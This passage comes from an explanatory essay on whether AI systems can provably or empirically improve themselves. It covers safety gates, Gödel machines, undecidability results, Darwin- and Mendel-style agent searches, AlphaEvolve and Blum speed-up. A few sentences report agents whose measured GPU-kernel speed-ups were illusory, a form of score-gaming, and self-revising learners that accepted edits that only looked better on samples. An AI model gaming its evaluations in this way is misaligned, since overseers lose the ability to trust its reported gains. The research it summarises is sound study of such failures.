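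If a gate sometimes makes mistakes, those mistakes also accumulate. A gate that wrongly accepts 1% of harmful changes lets through about 10 for every 1,000 proposed. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers gates whose error rate falls over time. If the chance of a wrong acceptance at the nth proposal is 1/n², the expected number of wrong acceptances stays below 1.65, however many proposals there are. The paper proves that a classifier gate cannot reduce its error rate this quickly and also keep accepting good changes at a useful rate. It contrasts this with a gate that verifies each change, where the benefits can grow in proportion to the number of updates.

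*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires statistical evidence for each update and limits the chance of ever accepting one that is not an improvement. A developer who will tolerate a 5% chance might allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. As the allowance shrinks, each new test needs more evidence or misses more real improvements. The limit on errors applies only to a specified evaluation objective. If the objective were the one-minute score in the table, all three updates could pass.

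### The Gödel machine

A system can avoid accepting bad changes by requiring a proof that each change is worthwhile before making it. The best-known such design is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It starts with two programs that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver that interacts with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs that rewriting the machine's own code would be worthwhile.

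The proofs start from axioms stored in the machine. These describe its hardware, its initial code, the available information about its environment, and its utility function, which is typically the total expected reward over the rest of its lifetime. The proof searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what it reads from the machine's own memory. It searches for a proof that switching to some new program now has higher utility than leaving the current code running. When it finds one, the machine runs the new program, which can rewrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

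Such a proof only needs to show which utility is higher, without calculating the utilities. In Schmidhuber's example, the environment gives a reward each time the machine presses a lever. If the initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that brings no reward, a short proof can show that it is better to abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

The machine searches for proofs systematically, by running small programs that write them. Each program w has a starting probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, the search runs every w whose probability is at least 1/2ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A program with probability 1/1,024 thus gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11 and 1,024 in phase 20. If w would find a proof, the search takes longer than w alone by a constant factor of roughly 1/P(w), which is about 10³⁰ for a program specified by 100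 binary choices. The machine can later replace its proof searcher with a faster one, but it must first find a proof that justifies the replacement.

Schmidhuber proves that any change the machine makes is "globally optimal", because "leaving the current code running" includes every change that code would later make. Suppose switching now would bring a total reward of 100, but the unchanged machine would find a better program next month and earn 120. Then switching now is not the better choice, and there should be no proof that it is. The machine therefore doesn't accept a small gain that would prevent a larger one it was going to find.

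In the theorem, "globally optimal" means that a change is better than what the unchanged machine would have done, not that it is better than every possible program. A program that would earn 1,000 is left out of the comparison if the machine would never find a proof in its favour. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the hardware or the environment, and a proof from false axioms could justify a harmful change.

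Even with true axioms and unlimited time, the machine will miss real improvements. Schmidhuber acknowledges this, citing Gödel's theorem that there are true statements the axioms cannot prove. Moser and colleagues prove that any sound gate that relies on a fixed system of proof misses infinitely many improvements. Under their simple score, if p runs some program M and then outputs 1, while q outputs 1 immediately, then q is better than p exactly when M never halts. A program can list everything that a fixed set of axioms proves. If the axioms proved every true statement of the form "q is better than p", a program could therefore list all the programs that never halt, which is impossible. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a programmer could add them to the list by hand, so it must miss infinitely many.

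For example, suppose a program p runs the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF set theory, then outputs 1 if the machine halts. If ZF is consistent, p never outputs anything, and replacing p with "print 1" is an improvement. But a gate that accepts only proofs in ZF can never approve the change, because ZF cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

A less strict rule would allow the change from p to "print 1". Schmidhuber also describes a machine that makes any change it can prove will do no harm. "Print 1" has the highest possible score, so it cannot be worse than p, and the machine can prove this without using any facts about ZF.

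The less strict rule still fails for some other scores. The following example is from neither paper. Suppose a program scores 1 if it halts on every input and 0 otherwise. We write two programs, p and q, that both look for a proof that q scores at least as high as p. Program p ignores its input, searches through all possible proofs, and halts only if it finds such a proof. On input x, q checks only the first x proofs, loops forever if such a proof is among them, and halts otherwise. If a proof exists, p halts on every input and q does not, so the proved statement is false. Therefore, if the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists. In that case q always halts and p never does, so the machine misses a real improvement from p to q.

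Schmidhuber is not troubled by such limits, arguing that if there is no proof that a change is useful, "humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt changes after trying them out, without proof. This lets them make improvements that a sound Gödel machine would have to pass over, though they also make mistakes that it would avoid.

### Designs that are easier to check

The main objection to applying these theorems to AI is that they are worst-case results. They rule out a gate that is right about every possible program, including programs written to defeat it. Engineers can restrict themselves to designs whose behaviour is easy to establish. Moser and colleagues agree that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted settings.

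Schmidhuber points out that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. A real computer also has finite memory, so in principle one can find out whether a program on it halts by running it until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But even 1,000 bits of memory have too many possible states for any computer to go through, so the obstacle for real machines is the amount of computation that checking requires, not undecidability.

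In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a non-trivial requirement on its outputs. But engineers can start from a finite set of operations that they have proved acceptable and build an unlimited number of models from them, each guaranteed to meet the requirement. Melo and colleagues conclude that the guarantee should come from the architecture rather than from a test of the finished model.

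One example is the rule that a motor controller must never request a speed above 50. No gate can decide, for every possible controller, whether it follows this rule. But if a controller's last step replaces any number above 50 with 50, the controller follows the rule whatever the rest of its code does. A gate that accepts only controllers with this last step is sound, but it isn't complete, because it rejects controllers that never request more than 50 for other reasons.

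A similar method can guarantee improvements on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Suppose p finds factors of large numbers, and q is a new program for the same task. We can build a third program that runs q for one minute, multiplies the factors it returns to check them, and runs p if they are wrong or missing. The combined program solves every case that p solves, plus any that only q solves within the minute, though it may take up to a minute longer than p. This holds even if nobody understands how q works. But the method does not work for tasks such as giving good strategic advice, where there is no quick way to check the answer.

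*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion, that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, which it equates with narrow systems. It uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. This result does not support such a general conclusion. For example, a program could start by returning n and repeatedly apply the "add one" change to itself. It would compute a new function after every change, yet an easy proof shows that its output would never be negative. The program is also certainly narrow, so narrow systems are not always ones whose behaviour has stopped changing.

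Engineers have also designed self-improving systems with restrictions from the start. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that builds models of itself and its environment as it gains experience. Its designers prevent it from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, and they expect it to do its best with limited knowledge and resources, not to behave optimally. A prototype learned to hold a spoken and gestural dialogue by observing people. Zhang and colleagues give a formal reason for putting such restrictions outside the program. If a program can rewrite all of its own code, some sequence of changes will alter any safety rule in that code, and the same is true of the evaluator that enforces the rule.

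Restricting the designs may exclude the best one, because the gate may be unable to check it. The theorems do not establish how much improvement is lost this way. A sound gate misses infinitely many improvements, but a single missed improvement is enough to produce infinitely many, because a programmer can add any number of comments to its code. The missed designs might include a far more capable AI, or they might all resemble the program that waits for a contradiction in set theory.

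## Improving by trial and test instead of proof

A program can reach the right answer to some questions that no program can decide, if it may revise its answer and never has to declare it final. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold each published a theory of such trial-and-error procedures in 1965. An answer is limit-computable if some program prints a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right one.

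Halting questions have answers of this kind. The program's first guess about every machine is "runs forever". It then runs all the machines side by side, and changes its guess about a machine to "halts" when that machine stops. These are its guesses for three machines from the Busy Beaver contest:

| Machine | After 5 steps | After 1 million steps | After 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state champion (halts on step 6) | runs forever | halts | halts |
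| Five-state champion (halts on step 47,176,870) | runs forever | runs forever | halts |
| Antihydra (unknown) | runs forever | runs forever | runs forever |

Each guess changes at most once, because a machine that has stopped never starts again, so every guess is eventually right. But Antihydra's entry after 50 million steps is the same as the five-state champion's entry after a million steps, which was wrong.

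No program can determine, for every machine, when the guess has settled. Lu proves this by showing that a reliable stopping rule would turn limit computation back into ordinary computation. If a rule always stopped at a step where the current guess was right, we could run it on any machine, read off the guess, and solve the halting problem. This would work even if the rule didn't prove that the guess was final. A rule such as "stop when the guess has not changed for a million steps" is easy to program, but it gives the wrong answer for the five-state champion.

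Trial and error can settle exactly the questions that a program with a halting oracle could answer, a classical result called the limit lemma. Given a series of guesses, such a program can query the oracle about whether the current guess will ever change, and move on to the next guess until the answer is no. Conversely, a program with a halting oracle makes only finitely many queries before it answers. We can rerun it repeatedly, replacing the oracle with our current guesses about which programs halt, and its output settles once the guesses it uses have settled.

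Trial and error cannot determine in general whether a program halts on every input. Suppose the guesses of some program G always settled on the right answer. We could then write a program r that, on input n, searches G's guesses about r, starting from the nth, and halts when it finds a "no". If the guesses settle on "no", r finds one for every n, so it halts on every input and "no" is wrong. If they settle on "yes", r runs forever whenever it starts after the last "no", so "yes" is wrong.

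### A search that never gives a verdict

Suppose a developer has 1,000 designs and 100 tasks with known answers, and scores each design by the number of tasks it eventually gets right, with no time limit. The developer runs all the designs side by side and always uses the one with the most right answers so far, breaking ties by list order. Each design's count can rise at most 100 times, so the counts can rise at most 100,000 times in total. After the last rise, the developer is using the highest-scoring of the 1,000 designs.

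No program can tell, for every such list, when the last rise has happened. A design with 60 right answers might be stuck in a loop on the other 40 tasks or one step from finishing them. The search can succeed despite the theorems about gates because it runs forever, whereas a gate has to give a verdict and stop. The developer benefits from the best design as soon as it is in use, but has no general way to know when it is safe to stop running the other 999.

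### Rewriting the improver

A system might also rewrite the procedure that improves it. Lu proves that this does not enlarge the class of questions the system can decide, as long as a program can carry out each rewriting. The system's solver, tests and improver are data that one fixed program can store and update. That program follows the system step by step, runs whichever improver is current, and stops when the system answers. If the system correctly answers every instance of a yes-or-no question, so does the fixed program, which means the question was already computable.

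The number of rewritings or levels makes no difference, because an improver of improvers, or a stack of a thousand such levels, is still one program. Going beyond the halting problem by trial and error would require limits of limits, in which each guess depends on other guesses that have not yet settled. A stack of improvers that stops and gives an answer does not take such limits, however deep it is.

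Lu says that this does not limit practical improvement. In one of his examples, an agent that can already solve some computable task slowly stores its answers in a table. Once it has worked out which numbers up to a million are prime, it can look up any of them immediately, and it can then extend the table to a billion. The range of questions that it can answer quickly grows forever, although it never solves a problem outside the original class. Better training methods, shorter programs and wiser choices of what to learn can all bring gains of this kind.

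### When a learner can do without its teacher

Lu also tested stopping rules on learners that start out with a teacher. The experiment extends the earlier example in which a teacher secretly chooses some binary digits and answers "yes" if they add up to an odd number. The inputs had 8, 12 or 16 digits. Most of the inputs the learner saw came from a common group that contained a quarter of all possible inputs, and the rest came from the full set. In the hardest condition, only 1% came from the full set.

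With this mixture, a learner can do well using the wrong rule. It can answer every input in the common group correctly and still be wrong on half of all possible inputs. Such a learner errs on 5% of the inputs it meets when 10% of them come from the full set, and on only 0.5% in the hardest condition.

Lu compared six rules for removing the teacher, with 600 learning tasks for each mixture. Four of them behaved as follows:

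| Rule for removing the teacher | Removed, 1% mixture | Removed with error above 2%, 1% mixture | Removed, 10% mixture | Removed with error above 2%, 10% mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions have stopped changing | 100% | 0.67% | 99.83% | 32.17% |
| No errors on 252 fresh test inputs | 90.67% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| The examples seen leave only one possible rule | 4.83% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| The learner has asked a supplied set of sufficient questions | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

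The target error rate under the second rule is at most 2%. A learner with a higher error rate has less than a 0.63% chance of getting 252 test inputs in a row right. The rule allows up to eight attempts, so the total chance of wrongly passing such a learner stays below 5%.

In the hardest condition, the learners that passed had an average error of 0.335%, well within the target. But each must have erred on either none of the inputs or 0.5% of them, so about two thirds had learned the wrong rule. The third rule for when the teacher could leave would have rejected those learners, but it almost never allowed the teacher to leave. A learner needs at least two examples from outside the common group to identify the correct rule, but fewer than 1 in 100 inputs came from there, and the experiment capped learning at between 32 and 64 examples.

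The fourth rule did best on every measure. It needed only 12 answers from the teacher on average, against about 950 for the statistical rule in the hardest condition. But it works only if someone supplies a set of questions known to be sufficient, and no program can produce such a set for every program. Without such a set, a developer must choose between accepting a test that allows rare errors and waiting for a guarantee that may never come.

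In a second experiment, learners could revise the program that chose their questions. Halfway through, Lu changed the common group without telling them. He measured the share of inputs whose answers the learner could already be sure of, averaged over its questioning. After the change, the share for 12-digit inputs was 9% with an unrevised program and 50% with a revised one. A simple standard method that chose questions afresh each time reached 53% with far less computation. Before the change, the self-revising learners accepted edits that scored better on their samples but brought no real gain.

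### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Practical self-improving systems use tests instead of the proofs that a Gödel machine requires. In 2013, Nivel and colleagues described a system that grew from a small "seed" of human-written code, adding components as it learned and discarding those that performed poorly. Once language models could write software, researchers could apply the same principle to an agent's entire code.

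*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. Its search starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives it one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The search keeps an archive of agents and in each round picks a parent from it, favouring agents that score well and have few children so far. The parent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The search then tests the resulting agent on coding tasks and archives it if it still works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

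After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, it rose from 14% to 38%. Luck and adaptation to that sample probably explain part of the larger gain on those tasks.

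The new agents could view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage without rewriting the whole file, make several attempts at a task, and use a language model to choose the best attempt. These changes also helped with other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent developed on SWE-bench reached 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's rate, although the search had not used Polyglot to select it.

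Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never worked on their successors, and progress was good at first but then slowed. In the other, the search had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. The full system did better than both. Its archive helped in the SWE-bench run, where the line leading to the best agent included agents from rounds 4 and 56 that scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected those agents and ended the line.

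The search could not change the language model, the way it chose parents, or the benchmarks. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The search also relied on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is better at improving itself. This is plausible because editing its own code is a coding task, but it may not hold for systems that improve in other ways.

### AlphaEvolve and the need for a scorer

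Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) uses a similar search to improve algorithms rather than the agent doing the searching. It keeps a population of candidate programs for solving a given problem. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model alters some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. The user usually supplies the evaluator. If the problem is to pack as many discs as possible into a square, for instance, the evaluator can check that the discs don't overlap and count them.

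People therefore still decide what counts as better, which can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which goals, constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had left out only when they saw the first results.

AlphaEvolve can contribute to self-improvement indirectly, by making the next model cheaper to produce. According to Lu, its reported uses include improving the algorithms and infrastructure that train AI models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that algorithms the system optimised now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also beat two other open systems on six of nine problems, with equal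 budgets. These comparisons suggest that the method doesn't depend on one company's resources.

### Better use of test results

Later systems mostly kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and tried to get more information from each test. The Huxley–Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants have performed, because a good agent doesn't always have good descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, this method could do what a Gödel machine does if it had the true long-run productivity of each line of descent. But that productivity depends on agents that do not exist yet, so the search has to estimate it from the descendants it has already tested.

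*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that gives an agent more evidence when it edits itself. Earlier systems show the agent a record of one failed task. This one can also show it records of several tasks, to reveal a recurring weakness, or a record of how an agent from another line handled the same task. For example, one agent's fix may fail because the agent never ran the project's tests, while another agent ran them and succeeded. Comparing the two records makes the cause much easier to find.

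Liu and colleagues compared it with the Huxley–Gödel Machine, giving both the same model, starting agent and budget of 200 evaluations. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent solved 68.3%, the Huxley version 73.3% and the Mendel version 78.3%. Each gap is only three tasks, and there were few repeated runs, so chance could account for much of the difference. The gaps were wider on Polyglot, where the starting agent solved 50.8%, the Huxley version 77.9% and the Mendel version 93.2%. The Mendel version's Polyglot score fell to 74.6% without the comparison across lines and to 79.7% without the comparison across tasks.

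The researchers then tested the agents from the Polyglot search on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The starting agent solved 16.7% of tasks, the Mendel agent solved 26.7%, and the Huxley agent solved 13.3%. The Huxley agent's 3.4-point drop from the starting agent may be noise, but we would also expect occasional drops like this if "better" depends on how agents are scored.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the headline results of several such systems on subsets of SWE-bench, including 53% for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, 50% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 56.7% for the Huxley version and 78.3% for the Mendel version. The systems used different language models, and the Mendel search began with an agent that already solved 68.3%, more than the final agents of the other three. It gained 10 points, compared with 30 for the Darwin version, so the figures don't show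 a steady rise in the power of self-improvement.

### Does a better agent make a better improver?

The intelligence explosion requires each system to be a better designer than the last, so a test of it has to compare improvers, not just the agents they produce. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends giving the old and new improvers the same starting agent, total resources and evaluation. It mentions Hyperagents, a system that can rewrite the part of itself that proposes rewrites. The system's developers compared it with a version in which that part stayed fixed.

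*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind that the company Weco AI ran on AIDE², an AI research agent. The test used two nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving a heuristic algorithm, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data that the research agent never sees. Because every version has the same budget, a higher score has to come from using it better.

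In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks not used in the search, including one in weather forecasting. Weco chose its own product as the main comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

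On a separate set of tasks, cheating became less common as agents were selected for higher scores, even though such selection could reward it. The tasks asked for faster versions of small programs that run on graphics chips, and Srikanth and colleagues checked whether the measured speed-up survived when they used each program to train a real model. The speed-up failed this check in 55% of cases for the first agent and 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent. The final agent also repaired a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. But one new rule, meant to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores, never changed which solution was chosen.

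Throughout this run, the outer agent, which rewrote the agents that wrote the code for each task, was Weco's production agent. The agents it rewrote improved, but it stayed the same. To see whether an improved agent would be better at rewriting, the researchers ran what they call an ignition test. Three runs used the agent from step 47 as the rewriter, and three used the production agent. All six started from the same research agent and lasted 50 steps. The average final score was 0.780 with the step 47 agent and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the step 47 agent got close to their final score in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to draw a conclusion.

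This result seems to conflict with the control in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where progress slowed when improved agents could not work on their successors. The starting agents may explain the difference. The Darwin search began with a deliberately simple agent, which left a lot of room for better tools, whereas Weco's production agent was already good at rewriting, so a somewhat better research agent had less to add.

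AI developers also measure this on their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the speed-up its models achieved on training code had risen from about 3 times to about 52 times. Rice's theorem does not cover speed, so timing the code is enough to check such a gain. But Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) found no sustained doubling of the pace of research attributable to AI. The two findings are compatible, because if running a piece of code takes a tenth of a project's time, making it 52 times as fast shortens the project by just under 10%.

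### What finite runs reveal about limits

An accepted design that also does well on fresh tasks is direct evidence that a better design could be found with the resources used in that run. The systems above provide many examples, and the theorems about gates do not conflict with them, because each search used tests with a limited budget. But the evidence covers a narrow range of designs. The searches for better agents rewrote only the code around the language model and left the model unchanged, so they do not show how far a search over the models themselves could go.

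Self-improvement often stalls in practice. In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which models that criticised and revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, and often got worse without outside information about what was right. They note that the Darwin Gödel Machine also depends on benchmarks that people designed. A stall can have several causes. The test may leave little room for improvement, as Polyglot does for an agent that solves 93.2% of it. The model may be too weak to propose the next change, the scores too noisy to detect it, or the budget too small.

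A stall may also be temporary. AIDE² accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The run ended at step 99, after 14 steps without an accepted rewrite, but it had gone 21 steps without one before the third rewrite and again before the seventh. Whether a search that can run forever will ever accept another design is a halting question, since we can write a program that runs the search and halts at the next acceptance. No general rule can answer this question for every search, however long the record of past results.

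Test results alone also cannot show that a task is beyond all programs. Lu proves that any finite list of yes-or-no answers fits both a computable question and one as hard as the halting problem. Answering "no" everywhere outside the list gives a computable question. Taking the full table of halting answers and overwriting the finitely many entries on the list gives a hard one. Even if one agent fails a task a million times, another program might succeed. As with Hall's evidence from science, a long run of improvements does not rule out a distant limit.

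## Tasks for which there is no best program

Kleene's recursion theorem rules out a computable improver only for extensional scores, and speed is not extensional. But even a procedure that could make any correct program faster would not always lead to a fastest one. In *A Machine-Independent Theory of the Complexity of Recursive Functions* (1967), the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some tasks have no fastest program. For every program that does such a task, another does it very much faster.

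The exact statement uses a computable function R to set the size of the speed-up. With R(t) = 2ᵗ, for example, a new program that takes t steps counts as faster only if the old one takes at least 2ᵗ steps. If the old program takes a million steps, the new one may take at most 19. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) states that for any such R, however fast it grows, there is a computable function f, defined on every input, such that every program for f has another that is faster by R on all but finitely many inputs. Leonid Levin's lecture notes *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) note that the theorem holds even for tasks with yes-or-no answers.

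A task can have an endless series of faster programs, even though the number of steps on any one input is a whole number and cannot fall forever. Each program is faster than the one before it on all but finitely many inputs. The improvement may start at a later input each time, so any single input is sped up only finitely many times.

### A function that punishes fast programs

The following version simplifies the proof in van Emde Boas's survey. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let g be a tower of 2s, so that g(1) = 2, g(2) = 4, g(3) = 16, g(4) = 65,536 and g(5) = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. To find f(x), we run each program j below x on input x for at most g(x − j) steps. We then take the programs that finish within their limit on x but did not do so on any smaller input. We set f(x) to one more than the largest of their answers, or to 0 if there are no such programs.

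Any program that finishes within its allowance on some input therefore gives the wrong value of f on the first such input. So if program 7 computes f correctly, it must take more than g(x − 7) steps on every input x above 7.

The obvious way to compute f is slow because it simulates program 1, which has the largest allowance. But program 1 can affect f at most once. If it first finishes in time on input 9, a faster program can store the first nine values of f in a table and ignore program 1 from then on. If program 1 never finishes in time, the faster program can ignore it from the start. We can drop program 2 in the same way, and then program 3. Beyond the stored table, these are the largest allowances that remain to be simulated:

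| Programs ignored | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

To beat program 7, we ignore programs 1 to 8. The largest allowance left is then g(x − 9), which is so far below g(x − 7) that the new program is exponentially faster even when we include the time spent running the simulations. For a more demanding R, we choose a g that grows faster.

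Each exponential speed-up extends the range of inputs a program can reach by only one, because f becomes exponentially harder from one input to the next. With a limit of 100,000 steps for the largest allowance, the program that ignores nothing can reach input 5, and the program that ignores program 1 can reach input 6.

Speed-up also means that a computer a thousand times as fast as another has no advantage in computing some functions, as Hartmanis and Hopcroft point out in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (1971). For any program that computes such a function on the fast computer, there is another program that finishes sooner on the slow one, on all but finitely many inputs.

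### Why no procedure finds the faster program

A developer who wants to ignore program 1 has to know how long a table to store, which depends on whether and when program 1 will finish within its allowance. The proof shows only that a suitable table exists. Van Emde Boas remarks that people new to the proof often mistakenly think it constructs the faster program.

To ignore programs 1 to 3, the developer only needs to know how many of them will ever finish in time. The new program can simulate all three until that many have done so, and then drop them. The number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so one of four known programs is both correct and fast. If the developer guesses too low, the program may produce up to three wrong answers, and if the guess is too high, it never drops the slow simulations.

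Blum proved the following theorem in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms* (1971), given here as Van Emde Boas states it. Let f be a computable function with a value for every input, and let R be sufficiently large. Then no program can turn every program for f into another program for f that is faster by R on all but finitely many inputs.

R has to be large because small gains can be mechanical. A Turing machine can be redesigned by rote to handle several symbols at once, which makes it faster by a constant factor. The theorem rules out even a procedure that works only for one particular f and runs forever or returns nonsense when given a program for anything else. But it rules out only procedures that succeed on every program for f, so one that succeeds on all the programs a developer is likely to write could still exist.

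The new program must also be right on every input. If a few errors are acceptable, we can ignore programs 1 to 3 without storing a table, and the resulting program is fast but may be wrong on up to three inputs. Blum proved that, for large enough R, if every program for a function has a speed-up of this imperfect kind, then a program can find these speed-ups. A program can also find speed-ups for some natural tasks, such as recognising the theorems of arithmetic, if the new program only has to be much faster on infinitely many inputs.

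Blum claimed in 1967 that speed-up was not mechanical, but acknowledged in 1971 that his argument was faulty. He had shown that no program can print a list of programs for f that includes, for every program for f, a much faster one. If there were such a list, we could run all its members side by side, and nothing on the list would be much faster than the combination. His result does not exclude a procedure that speeds up one program over and over. Each program it produced would be faster than the one before, but some other program for f could be faster than all of them.

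### Levin's search

Other tasks do have a program that is close to the best. Blum's 1967 paper includes a function that takes an enormous number of steps to compute but has a "nearly quickest" program. In 1973 Levin published a single method that is nearly the fastest for every problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes Levin's method, which runs all programs side by side and checks their outputs. A program of l bits gets 1/2ˡ of the running time. In a simple variant, the first program runs on every second step, the second on every second step that remains, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. If an l-bit program can find and check the answer in t steps, Levin's search takes at most 2ˡ × t steps. The Gödel machine uses the same idea to search for proofs.

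The factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem becomes. If an undiscovered program could factor numbers in a time that grows with the square of their length, Levin's search would already factor them in a time that grows no faster. This does not contradict Blum's theorem, because the answers to his yes-or-no tasks are as hard to check as to compute.

Suppose the best program is only 20 characters long, or 160 bits, and would solve the problem in a microsecond. The factor 2¹⁶⁰ is about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, so Levin's search might need 1.5 × 10⁴² seconds, more than a trillion trillion times the age of the universe. This guarantee is only an upper limit, and a shorter program may find the answer sooner. Hutter notes that researchers have carefully applied versions of the method to some difficult machine-learning problems.

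### Hutter's algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm does without a quick check of the answer. It starts from a correct but possibly slow program and an input x, and divides its time among three processes. One spends 10% of the time listing proofs, looking for a proof that some program p computes the same function as the original within a time limit t(x). Another spends 10% on working out the values of these limits for the input x. The third spends 80% on running whichever program has the lowest limit so far, at first the original one, in bursts of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on until one of them finishes. For every p with such a proof, the total time is at most

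5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x.

Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, known as matrices, takes about 2n³ steps by the school method. Faster methods exist, but nobody knows whether any method can do it in n² log n steps. If such a method exists and has the required proofs, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as that method on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the method.

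The constants determine how large "large enough" is. If p and its time limit total 200 bits, d is 40 × 2²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁶¹. If the proof is L bits long, c is roughly 40 × 2ᴸ⁺¹ × L², leaving out a further constant. A proof of 125 characters has L = 1,000, which makes c about 9 × 10³⁰⁸ steps, and a real proof that a program is correct would be far longer. On any computer people could build, the search for proofs would find nothing useful. The algorithm would run the slow program it started with and take up to about five times as long as that program would alone.

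The computer scientist Richard Lipton calls algorithms of this sort "galactic" in his blog post *galactic algorithms* (2010). He defends them by arguing that their techniques often lead to practical algorithms, and that later improvements have sometimes made an impractical one usable. Hutter hopes that better theorem-provers could similarly shrink his algorithm's constants.

Hutter's algorithm also cannot match every program. Every program for Blum's function f has a vastly faster alternative, so some program for f must be vastly faster than Hutter's algorithm. That program cannot be proved correct from the axioms the algorithm uses, because if it could, Hutter's algorithm would be slower by no more than a constant factor. In a thesis, Akerlind finds that for many natural questions about the complexity of algorithms, what is provable similarly "falls unpleasantly short of what is actually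 true".

Hutter's algorithm itself cannot be proved correct from its own axioms, as Van Emde Boas pointed out to him. Such a proof would establish that the axioms are consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A gate that accepted only programs proved correct from those axioms would therefore reject the algorithm.

### Putnam's argument on a few bits

The case against a best program is much simpler for prediction, which is a large part of AI. Hilary Putnam used it in 1963 to criticise the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to turn reasoning from evidence into a formal system. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reduces Putnam's argument to a conflict between two demands on a predictor. No predictor can both be computable and eventually predict well on every sequence of bits that a program can generate.

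Take a predictor that goes by frequencies. If it has seen n bits and s of them were 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). We can defeat it by always choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2, and choosing 1 when there is a tie:

| Bits so far | Probability given to 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
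| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose a predictor estimates the probability of each bit from how often that bit has appeared so far. If the next bit is always the one the predictor rates less likely, with ties going to 1, the sequence is 10101…, and the predictor never does better than a coin flip. Another predictor that expects the bits to alternate gets every one right. The same construction works against any computable predictor. The defeating sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and choose the less likely bit at each step, so another predictor can run that program and predict every bit correctly.

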